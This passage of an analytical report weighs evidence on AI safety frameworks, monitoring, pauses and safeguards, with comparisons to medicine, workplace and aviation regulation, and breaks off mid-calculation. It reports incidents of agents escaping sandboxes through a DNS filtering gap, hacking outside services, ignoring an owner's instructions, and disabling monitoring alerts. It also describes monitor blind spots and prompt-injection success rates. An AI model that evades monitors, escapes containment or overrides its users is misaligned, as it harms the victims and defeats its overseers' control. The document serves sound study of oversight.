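Testing may also look worse than it is because companies have examined it most closely. Anthropic's July review covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so it could not have found incidents anywhere else. Released agents cause problems too. Daily Caller News Foundation cites a Reuters review of more than 24 posts in which Meta employees complained of unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent, including reading private messages. Meta called these isolated incidents. The 2026 record shows that testing was badly protected, but we can't use it to determine what share of all incidents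 happens there.

Frameworks also aim to prevent harm on a much larger scale than the 2026 incidents caused. A model breaking into a statistics portal arguably does not show that a policy against biological weapons failed. This argument is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control for days, because more capable agents might have done severe harm in the same way.

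### Or did the tests do their job?

The same events can also be read more favourably, because developers test models before release to find out whether they are dangerous, and these tests found that they were. AISI says this is "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". OpenAI did not release the research model, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of it.

This defence is strongest for AISI, because its own staff discovered the behaviour within days, stopped it, and found no harm. But AISI had not anticipated that agents would target real people, and it says that in several instances only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

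The defence is much weaker for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would attack outsiders. It discovered by accident that they would, after the victim had announced the break-in. Nobody at Anthropic learned anything from the April incidents until late July, so the incidents could not inform the company's decisions in between. Testing is supposed to reveal faults without hurting anyone, which these tests failed to do.

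The discovery may still have been valuable. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last we'll get. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He used this forecast to argue for slower development. If he is even roughly right, it was much better to learn about the problem in July 2026 than a year later. But OpenAI could have learned most of it in May from its own transcripts, without harming Hugging Face.

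### Do developers with fuller frameworks do better?

If safety frameworks prevent incidents, developers with more complete frameworks should have fewer incidents. People usually compare Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with xAI, because critics have often called xAI's safety practices thin.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on the social network X in July 2025. In early 2026, users got it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both incidents happened publicly in a released product, so they look like what you would expect from a company with light review before release.

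The Grok incidents are weak evidence about frontier frameworks, which mostly deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company could follow Anthropic's policy fully and still release an image generator that undresses people in photos. Ordinary product testing and content rules should prevent that, and a company that is good at one kind of safety may be bad at the other.

Counting break-ins is no better a way to compare companies, because the count depends on how hard each company has looked. A company that never looked would have none on record unless a victim complained. The companies with the fuller frameworks have more known break-ins, but they have also searched hard. OpenAI has the longest list, and Information Age reports that it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic has disclosed four cases, and it told the Australian inquiry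 that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

The companies also differ in how many hacking tests they run, how capable their models are, and how much freedom the models have. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent and to work in groups, and both traits contributed to the attack. These differences could easily matter more than the text of a framework. According to the business site Inc. Russia, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit by saying that all large developers face such risks and that the suit singles out one company. This argument serves OpenAI's interests, but the reports about Meta and Google give it some support.

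A fairer comparison would put different companies' agents through the same trial. The security company NewCore provided part of such a comparison in November, when it reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts succeeded. NewCore sells protection against agents, so it has a reason to publicise them. The figure would be much more informative alongside the number of attempts by Claude or ChatGPT in the same accounts.

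### Why counting incidents can't settle it yet

People don't agree on what to count. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use. A single article can also mix units. The headline of Cross's report refers to ten organisations, while the text begins with five known cases at three companies and, separately, AISI's ten runs.

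Several sources give larger counts. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives two figures from the complaint, which no court has yet tested. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of public reports kept by the security company Manifold. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gives by far the largest number.

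| Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic had disclosed by September | Muncaster |
| 27 | Incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents and had said so publicly, according to California | IBTimes UK |
| 59 | Public reports of harmful, unintended actions by agents, July 2025 to September 2026 | IT Brew |
| More than 80 | Incidents in which OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents, according to California | IBTimes UK |
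| More than 100 | Organisations worldwide that OpenAI had informed of incidents | Information Age |
| Tens of thousands | Security incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating | Mills |

AISI's and Anthropic's incident rates are not directly comparable. Ten of AISI's 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions, compared with six break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, so AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high. But all of AISI's agents had internet access, and AISI counted failed attempts. Anthropic included every run that might have had access and counted only successful break-ins.

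Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. In Manifold's ledger, the median delay between an agent's first action and disclosure was 70 days. The most recent months therefore look better than they were, because many of their incidents are not yet public. If a company introduced a safeguard in August, a low number of reported incidents in September would not show that the safeguard had worked.

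Better monitoring can raise the number of recorded incidents even when actual incidents fall. If a company halves its actual incidents from 20 to 10 but raises the share it detects from 30% to 90%, its recorded incidents rise from 6 to 9. Growth in use and capability also raises the count. Earlier models caused few break-ins partly because they weren't good at breaking in, so the low number doesn't show how well the safeguards of the time worked.

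There is also no control group. We can't see what OpenAI's year would have been like without its framework, and the large developers were all changing their practices in response to the same events. A developer could test a single safeguard by applying it to a random half of its test runs in a properly sealed environment, but nobody can randomly assign whole frameworks to companies.

Even with perfect records, serious incidents would be so few that if a developer's count halved, we would have little reason to rule out luck. Suppose a developer has six serious incidents in one half-year and three in the next, with the same amount of use and equally good detection. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, each of the nine incidents would be equally likely to occur in either period. The chance that three or fewer would occur in the second period is 130 in 512, or about 0.25. This is the one-sided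 p-value, the probability of a drop at least this large by luck alone.

A fall from 20 incidents to 10 has a p-value of about 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance. But this assumes that the incidents are independent, and AI incidents often aren't, because the same model or faulty set-up can cause several. If the incidents came in related pairs, the fall would be from 10 independent events to 5, and the p-value would be about 0.15.

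Small numbers can also hide a real improvement. If a safeguard halved the risk and there were nine incidents in all, the p-value would be below 0.05 only about one time in seven. A fall from six incidents to none would be more persuasive, with a p-value of about 0.016. Even then, the safeguard might not be the cause, because companies tend to tighten their rules after an unusually bad period, which is likely to be followed by a better one whatever they do.

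## What measured effect have particular constraints had?

A developer can measure the effect of a single constraint, although nobody can yet compare whole safety frameworks by counting incidents. Most of the measurements from 2026 come from OpenAI, which changed its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its measurements show more about how fast the company notices problems than about how often they occur.

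### A replay of the July attack

OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' behaviour in the July hacking test. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's expanded system, which has four layers, starting with the one that uses the least compute. Small classifiers check a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, for worrying patterns. When they flag something, a second model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then go through the monitored agent's whole history and run code to work out what happened. For sensitive work, a last automated check compares the transcript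 with network records, then determines whether to alert a person.

This arrangement saves a lot of computing power. If a reviewer model uses as much computing power to read a transcript as the agent used to produce it, reviewing every transcript would double the computing power used, whereas reviewing only the 10% that the classifiers flag would add 10%. But if the classifiers miss something, no later layer will check it.

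OpenAI is still assessing whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers don't flag. If an incident leaves one suspicious transcript and the classifiers miss it, the reviewer has a 5% chance of receiving it. If an incident leaves 59 and the classifiers miss them all, the chance of receiving at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The random sample is therefore much better at catching a swarm than a single agent that misbehaves once.

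OpenAI tested the monitoring system by running July's recorded activity through it. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene before the agents reached any outside service. In July, the company did not trace the attack to its agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it.

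The replay is useful evidence that the new system can recognise this kind of attack. But its designers already knew what the attack looked like, and no outsider has published a check of the result. A system that raised an alert every half-hour regardless of what happened would also have passed, so we need to know how often this one raises alerts about harmless work. Live agents might also change their behaviour in response to a monitor, which recorded agents can't do.

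We also can't know from the replay what people would have done with the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received a warning about the same test and let it continue. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. This makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June they seem to have wanted a good reason before stopping the run.

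### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, soon after the new monitors were introduced, a research model in training escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline. While trying to answer a question, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot.

The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today presents this as a success that let the team investigate during the run, but the run was still going partly because the automatic shutdown had failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

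The model therefore had up to 168 minutes after its escape (15 + 3 + 150), about nine-tenths of it after a person had seen the alert. A working shutdown could have cut this time by two and a half hours, whereas halving the detection time would have cut it by less than eight minutes.

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a remedy for this, the Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets its own ID, and the software that runs the model checks with the Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a person orders a stop, the Control Room rejects the job's further requests, so the model can't produce more output for it. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

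OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly write and change the code for their own jobs, and a shutdown that depends on each job's code is likely to fail in some of them. If the Control Room breaks down, the system refuses every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI applied this first to research on frontier models and also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

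If the Control Room had existed in September, and staff had used it as soon as they opened the alert, the model would have had less than 19 minutes. But 35 seconds is only the designed maximum for a stop, and the September shutdown was also supposed to work. Regular unannounced drills on live training runs would give us more evidence, provided OpenAI published the failures too.

### What monitors can miss

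The September alert is the best single piece of evidence for monitoring, because it caught a real escape that the designers had not seen in advance. But one success is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. A monitor that caught only one escape in five would have had a 20% chance of catching this one, and we hear mainly about the escapes that somebody caught.

A better test would be to plant simulated escapes in ordinary traffic without telling the people on duty. If the system caught 59 out of 59, we could be about 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of escapes like those, but the result wouldn't cover kinds of escape the testers hadn't thought of. OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and also audits current traffic.

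Coverage matters as much as accuracy. If a monitor covers only 60% of the work and catches 90% of the escapes there, it catches 54% of escapes overall. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For models above GPT-5.5 Thinking but below Astra, it monitors most work.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, begun on 21 July, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in an earlier version of the system. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They estimated how much of the agents' work OpenAI was monitoring and studied whether agents could disable the monitors.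 They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The exercise didn't cover the changes OpenAI was then making, so it doesn't show whether the expanded system has the same weaknesses.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company was affected and that OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The company was investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

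The Control Room refuses all requests when it breaks down, but that would not necessarily help if an agent silenced an alert. The Control Room would still be working and would never receive the order to stop the job. OpenAI would need a separate check that the alerts are working, preferably one that the agents can't edit.

If a developer punishes a model in training whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to behave well or to hide its reasoning. Alerts would become less frequent in both cases, so fewer alerts after training would be poor evidence of a safer model.

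### The cost of watching

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors. This overhead varies a lot between kinds of training and testing. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce output, as opposed to the computing that changes its weights. With a 20% overhead and a fixed budget, a developer could run about 17% less inference with monitoring than without it (1 − 1/1.2).

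eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as 20% more computing during development, which is probably too high. If monitored inference made up 40% of a project's computing, monitoring would add 8% to the total. eWeek also warns that the expense will squeeze margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. OpenAI has said it will not pass the cost directly to customers.

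Even 8% is a lot of money for a company that spends billions on computing, but the developer can plan for that cost, and monitoring doesn't require anyone to stop work unless something looks wrong. Staff also have to spend time investigating false alarms. Suppose agents produce a million transcripts a day, of which ten contain something serious. If the automated layers wrongly passed 0.1% of the harmless transcripts on to people, staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day and might well miss the ten serious ones.

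### Did the pauses change anything?

A pause prevents incidents in the work it stops, but any lasting benefit depends on what the developer changes before starting again.

OpenAI's first halt came right after the Hugging Face attack, when it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then went through the other jobs one at a time. Separately, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned frontier run on hold for longer while it ran smaller experiments.

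During this period, OpenAI isolated model-written code more strongly, removed vulnerable services shared between jobs, reduced accounts' permanent permissions, and extended its monitoring. It designed the new network controls so that compromising one job or service would not by itself give an agent internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* notes that the company moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

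About a month after OpenAI announced these changes, the model in the September incident reached the internet through a gap in DNS filtering. This suggests the August work on isolation was inadequate, though OpenAI had only started to introduce the stronger requirements by 18 August and may not have finished applying them to that run. The monitoring caught the escape within minutes. So the summer's work seems to have made escapes easier to notice without preventing them.

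Even that conclusion is based on two very different incidents. In July, about 1,200 agents were taking a hacking test with no behavioural monitoring, while in September a single model escaped during training. OpenAI had been more likely to monitor training even before the attack, so part of the difference in detection time may not be due to the August changes.

After 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day halt, with the models cut off from the live internet. OpenAI did not resume the run in which a model had escaped. TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned to retrain that model from scratch with further improvements to its alignment, which makes sense if the model had already learned to get around restrictions.

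OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the weaknesses they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Agents had used the same kinds of weakness in July, so these findings are the most convincing sign that the September halt did some good.

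Attacks on the barriers revealed those weaknesses, and OpenAI could have carried out the attacks while training continued. The halt kept any frontier model from training behind the faulty barriers in the meantime. It probably also made the work more urgent, since hundreds of researchers who want their models back give the security team a strong incentive to finish repairs. But they also put pressure on the team to declare the system safe prematurely.

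OpenAI also used the halt to set out new requirements. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case.

The pauses were also meant to address misalignment, and their effect on that is even harder to measure. The newsletter thezvi quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Better isolation doesn't fix misalignment. OpenAI says it now applies its alignment techniques at more stages of training, for example by improving the models that score behaviour and by training for honesty. Its announcement did not include rates of misbehaviour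 before and after these changes, which would be the natural way to judge the results.

An absence of reported incidents since 1 October would not settle the question either, because companies disclose incidents slowly. Even with full disclosure, the absence could be due to chance. If escapes had been happening independently about once a month and nothing had changed, there would still be a 14% chance (e⁻²) of two months without one.

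The two halts lasted 25 days in total, though they did not stop the same work. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. It also says that the later halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. A halt is blunter and more expensive than a 20% overhead on some of a company's computing, and a company is unlikely to repeat it often.

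OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra applied to release rather than training, so it offers no protection against harm during internal use. We can't count the incidents that a public release would have caused. The decision does show that OpenAI's standards can stop a commercial product, which is some evidence against the view that such standards are only for show. OpenAI could show whether the extra time made the model safer by running the same safety tests before and after its further work and publishing both sets of results.

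### Safeguards for customers

Safeguards on released models are easier to measure, because testers can attack the same model with and without them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its customer set-up could cut attacks on infrastructure by more than 99%, the largest effect measured so far.

This comparison is much closer to a proper experiment than anything we have on pauses. However, the company ran it on its own product. The customer set-up also combines several measures, so we can't tell from the figure which of them matters. Heavier use would cancel the gain only if customers ran more than 100 times as many tasks of that kind.

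Safeguards are harder to maintain against a person deliberately trying to misuse a model than against a model left to itself, because the person can keep trying. Bengio and colleagues give a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A developer could then truthfully report that the safeguard stopped 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who made 30 attempts would have about an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

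OpenAI says that its joint attacks on its own biological-misuse safeguards with government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI are among the collaborations that have led to practical security improvements. That is a good reason to invite outside testers, but we can't use the number of vulnerabilities they help fix to work out how many remain.

Testers can also measure how long an expert needs to defeat a safeguard. This can be more informative than a success rate, since few people will spend weeks on an attack that once took minutes. But if an expert finds an attack in 40 hours and shares it, everyone else may be able to repeat it in a few minutes until the developer fixes the flaw. The developer's repair time is therefore as important as the expert's search time, and a test that measures only search time overstates the safeguard's strength.

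A developer should also judge a filter by how many harmless requests it refuses. If people make 100 million harmless requests a day, a filter that refuses 0.1% of them turns away 100,000. A company might accept that rate for a filter that covers only questions about pathogens, where there are fewer requests and more at stake, but it would soon irritate people if the filter covered every question about chemistry homework. Published results are most useful when they give the rate of successful attacks, the refusal rate and the computing power required for the same version of a filter, because a developer can easily improve any one of them by letting another get worse.

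### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also limit who gets a model, so that defenders can use it before attackers do. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, before models of that class went on general sale, and OpenAI did it in November with GPT-6 Cyber.

Before GPT-6 Cyber was released, OpenAI's researchers used it to find software flaws, which shows that defenders can benefit from early access. These findings don't establish how many attacks the restriction prevented, because attackers might never have found some of the flaws and might have found others before developers could fix them.

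Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws and repair 600 of them before a wider release, and attackers with the same model would have found 100 of the 1,000. The head start then denies attackers about 60 flaws and leaves them about 40. The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders repair in time, but announcements about such models tend to emphasise how many they found. Some users will also delay installing the repairs and remain exposed until they do.

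Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how often attackers exploit the flaws after the wider release in organisations that had early access and in similar ones that did not. The organisations that get early access are usually large and well defended, so comparing them with all other organisations would make the programme look more effective than it was. If there were more suitable applicants than places, the developer could largely solve this problem by choosing among them at random.

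### How strong is the evidence?

The constraints below are ranked by how well the evidence supports them, not by how useful they are likely to be, so one near the bottom may still be worth adopting.

| Rank | Constraint | Best evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring | TechSpot: alert within 15 minutes of a real escape. The Tribune: alert more than 30 hours before the breach in a replay | One live case, and a replay of an attack the designers knew | Moderate for faster detection, weak for preventing harm |
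| 2 | Customer safeguards | OpenAI's experiments: attacks on infrastructure fell to less than 1% of the level in testing | Preliminary, run by the company, and several safeguards combined | Moderate to weak |
| 3 | Isolation of training and tests | OpenAI: its own models found weaknesses in the new barriers | A model escaped in September after the August changes had begun | Weak |
| 4 | Central stop control | Raj: output stops within 35 seconds of an order | A design limit rather than a record of real stops | Weak |
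| 5 | Limited release | Defenders found unknown flaws with GPT-6 Cyber and developers began to fix them | No comparison with what attackers would have found | Weak |
| 6 | Pauses and holds | The September halt gave OpenAI time to rebuild its training environment | No way to separate the pause from the work done during it | Very weak for any lasting effect |

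## What do medicines, devices, aircraft and workplaces show?

AI has had too few serious incidents, and too patchy a record of them, to show whether gates work. Other industries have had gates and inspections for decades. Regulators review medicines and medical devices before doctors can use them, inspect dangerous workplaces, and decide how far from an airport an airliner may fly. Researchers have compared outcomes under stricter and lighter checks. For workplaces, they could use a lottery that decided where inspectors would go.

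### Workplace inspections by lottery

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces is misleading. Inspectors often come because of an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit tend to be more dangerous. Injuries also usually fall after a sudden rise, whether or not anyone inspects, so an inspection made when injuries are at their peak appears to have caused the improvement.

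Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, largely avoided both problems. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected. The inspected firms afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury claim costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the full follow-up period.

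The study used workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that firms keep themselves. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if real ones fall. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the government fined a few of them for poor records, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress about the study. An AI developer that improves its monitoring can likewise record more incidents even if fewer occur. It would need a count that its monitoring can't affect, such as break-ins that victims discover themselves, though several of the victims in 2026 noticed nothing.

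The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. The 95% confidence interval for employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so they could rule out a large loss of jobs. The interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so they could have missed a substantial loss.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers knew which firms the agency had picked but not which others had been in the draw, so they had to choose comparison firms by matching.

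Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a later study by the same three researchers, who this time knew which workplaces had been in the draw. The study covered 13,251 workplaces in a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, those that OSHA picked had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

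OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it picked, so an inspection reduced injuries by about 4% (3 ÷ 0.8), or 0.8 injuries. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or $4,250 per injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on improvements. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces not picked in the draw.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each of the federal inspections prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

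However, the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* found no statistically significant effect in either a randomised trial of 2,520 worksites or a separate comparison of 7,045. But it could easily have missed a modest effect. For OSHA's warning letters, for example, it could rule out only a reduction of more than 22%. In estimates without random assignment, inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries by about 15% in the early 1980s, 8% in the late 1980s and 1% in the 1990s.

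These studies suggest that inspections probably prevent some injuries, perhaps a few per cent to 10 per cent. That is worth the $3,400 each visit costs. But the workplaces were already operating when the inspectors arrived, so the studies are evidence for checking whether people follow safety rules, not for making them wait for permission to start.

### Medicines and the cost of hurrying

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it. Under a law passed in 1992, the FDA collects fees from drug companies and in return promises to decide most applications by a deadline. Reviews became much faster. Researchers have used the change to study whether faster reviews lead to more safety problems.

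Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline, when reviewers might have lacked time to resolve their doubts. They first reported that 14% of these drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs, but the FDA found mistakes in their data. The corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 are 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A drug counted as having a problem if it left the market or acquired a "black box", the FDA's most serious label warning.

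Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed "a whole bunch" too. He published his raw data so that others could check it. The corrections reduced the difference between the groups from nearly fivefold to threefold. Fifteen per cent of 88 drugs is only about 13, and 5% of 226 is about 11, so a few misclassified drugs can change the result a lot. Still, a gap as large as the corrected one would rarely arise by chance.

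Besides luck and rushed reviews, differences between the drugs themselves could explain why those approved near the deadline cause more trouble later. A drug with worrying trial results gives reviewers more to argue about, so they may take all the time they have. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised a similar objection to a follow-up that Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2012, arguing that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also replied to the original study, and the agency has an interest in showing that its deadlines do no harm.

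In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) counted serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and found more of them for drugs with faster reviews, including 11% more deaths. She adjusted for how widely doctors used each drug, how new it was, and the age and condition of the patients. The fees companies paid the FDA made little difference once she accounted for review speed, so the extra risk seemed to come from hurried reviews rather than from the FDA's dependence on the companies' money.

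Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and found no significant link between review time and serious adverse events, although more novel drugs had more of these events. Novelty matters because the FDA gives promising new drugs priority, so the least familiar drugs often get the fastest reviews. But Olson also accounted for novelty, so it can't fully explain why the studies disagree. The share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons was about the same before and after 1992, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement because withdrawals are rare and many harmful drugs stay on sale with a warning.

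A faster review is also not necessarily worse. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the FDA could do the same work in fewer months. An AI company can likewise shorten a gate by hiring more testers, which is very different from giving the same testers less time.

Even if speed did cause some harm, its benefits could have been greater. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) proposed a way to compare the two. They estimated what earlier access to drugs was worth to patients and companies and converted it into years of life. In the version published in 2008, they estimated that the 1992 law and its successor gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated a loss of at most 56,000 life-years, based on drugs that were submitted under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

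On these figures, the gain was at least two and a half times the loss. But the gain is mostly an economic value expressed in life-years, not a count of people who survived. The loss excludes side effects of drugs that stayed on the market, where Olson found more harm. The estimate is a good reason to count the harm caused by delay, but only weak support for making every review faster. None of these studies compares reviewed drugs with unreviewed ones.

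### Devices approved first in Europe

Medical devices allow a comparison of two approval standards, one stricter than the other. During the period researchers studied, a company could sell a device in the European Union if it performed as intended and was likely to be safe. The United States often asked for more evidence that a high-risk device helped patients.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that gained European approval between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, regulators or manufacturers had issued safety alerts or recalls for 27% of the devices approved first in Europe (62 of 232) and 14% of those approved first in the United States (11 of 77). After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, the researchers estimated that devices approved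 first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.2.

The European group combines two kinds of device. Of the 309 devices, 206 gained approval in both places, and 129 of those went to Europe first. The other 103, which make up 44% of the European group, had European approval only. Some of their makers may never have applied in the United States, and others may have expected to fail there. The difference could therefore arise because stricter review improves devices, because it keeps bad ones out, or because companies take risky devices to the more lenient regulator. The last would raise Europe's recall rate without making any device safer elsewhere.

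American approval was also slow for devices that needed a full new application. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that among devices approved in both the EU and the US, the median gap between the two approvals was 36.3 months for these devices and one month for those that took the lighter American route. Hwang told TCTMD that the EU does a good job of approving devices quickly but has to weigh speed against the risks, and that the FDA could be more efficient with devices that have early, rigorous evidence of substantial benefit.

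However, he also described research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues on European doctors. The doctors hardly used devices that lacked trial results, and sales rose after the results came out. By waiting for evidence, they limited how many patients a premature approval could harm. AI users can't always wait for evidence. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it changed the model for people who were already using ChatGPT.

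Stricter review before sale doesn't reliably identify which medical devices will fail. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research in JAMA that found no major, consistent link between serious recalls and the clinical evidence companies had submitted beforehand. That evidence may still help regulators screen out dangerous devices. The study could include only approved devices, and if regulators had already rejected those with alarming results, the remaining results would be poor predictors of failure. Even so, the finding is a reason to keep monitoring devices after approval.

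Problems with devices were also hard to count. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a 2012 review, reports that manufacturers' notices about faulty devices in Britain rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Manufacturers had probably become more willing to report, since a twelvefold increase in danger would likely have led to more alerts from the regulator too. When the researchers behind those figures asked for data on 192 of the devices, only four manufacturers supplied it.

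### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation offers the clearest example of regulators allowing more as evidence of safety grows. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, flying on one engine. If an engine failed, the crew could land before the other engine was likely to fail too. The rule made sense for the piston engines of the time, but it later forced twin-engine jets to take long detours when crossing oceans.

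In 1985 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, under a scheme called extended-range twin-engine operations (ETOPS). In 1988 it added a step to 180 minutes for airlines with a year's experience at 120, and in 2007 it set general rules for longer distances. Each step depends on how often the aircraft's type of engine shuts down in flight across the world's fleet. The permission applies to a particular combination of aircraft and engine, and the airline must also show that it can maintain and operate that combination.

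The permitted shutdown rate falls as the distance grows. If r is the rate per engine-hour, a flight lasts T hours and the airport is d hours away, then the chance of losing one engine and then the other before landing is roughly

2rT × rd

The first part is the chance that either engine fails during the flight, and the second is the chance that the remaining engine fails on the way to the airport. For a ten-hour flight, this gives:

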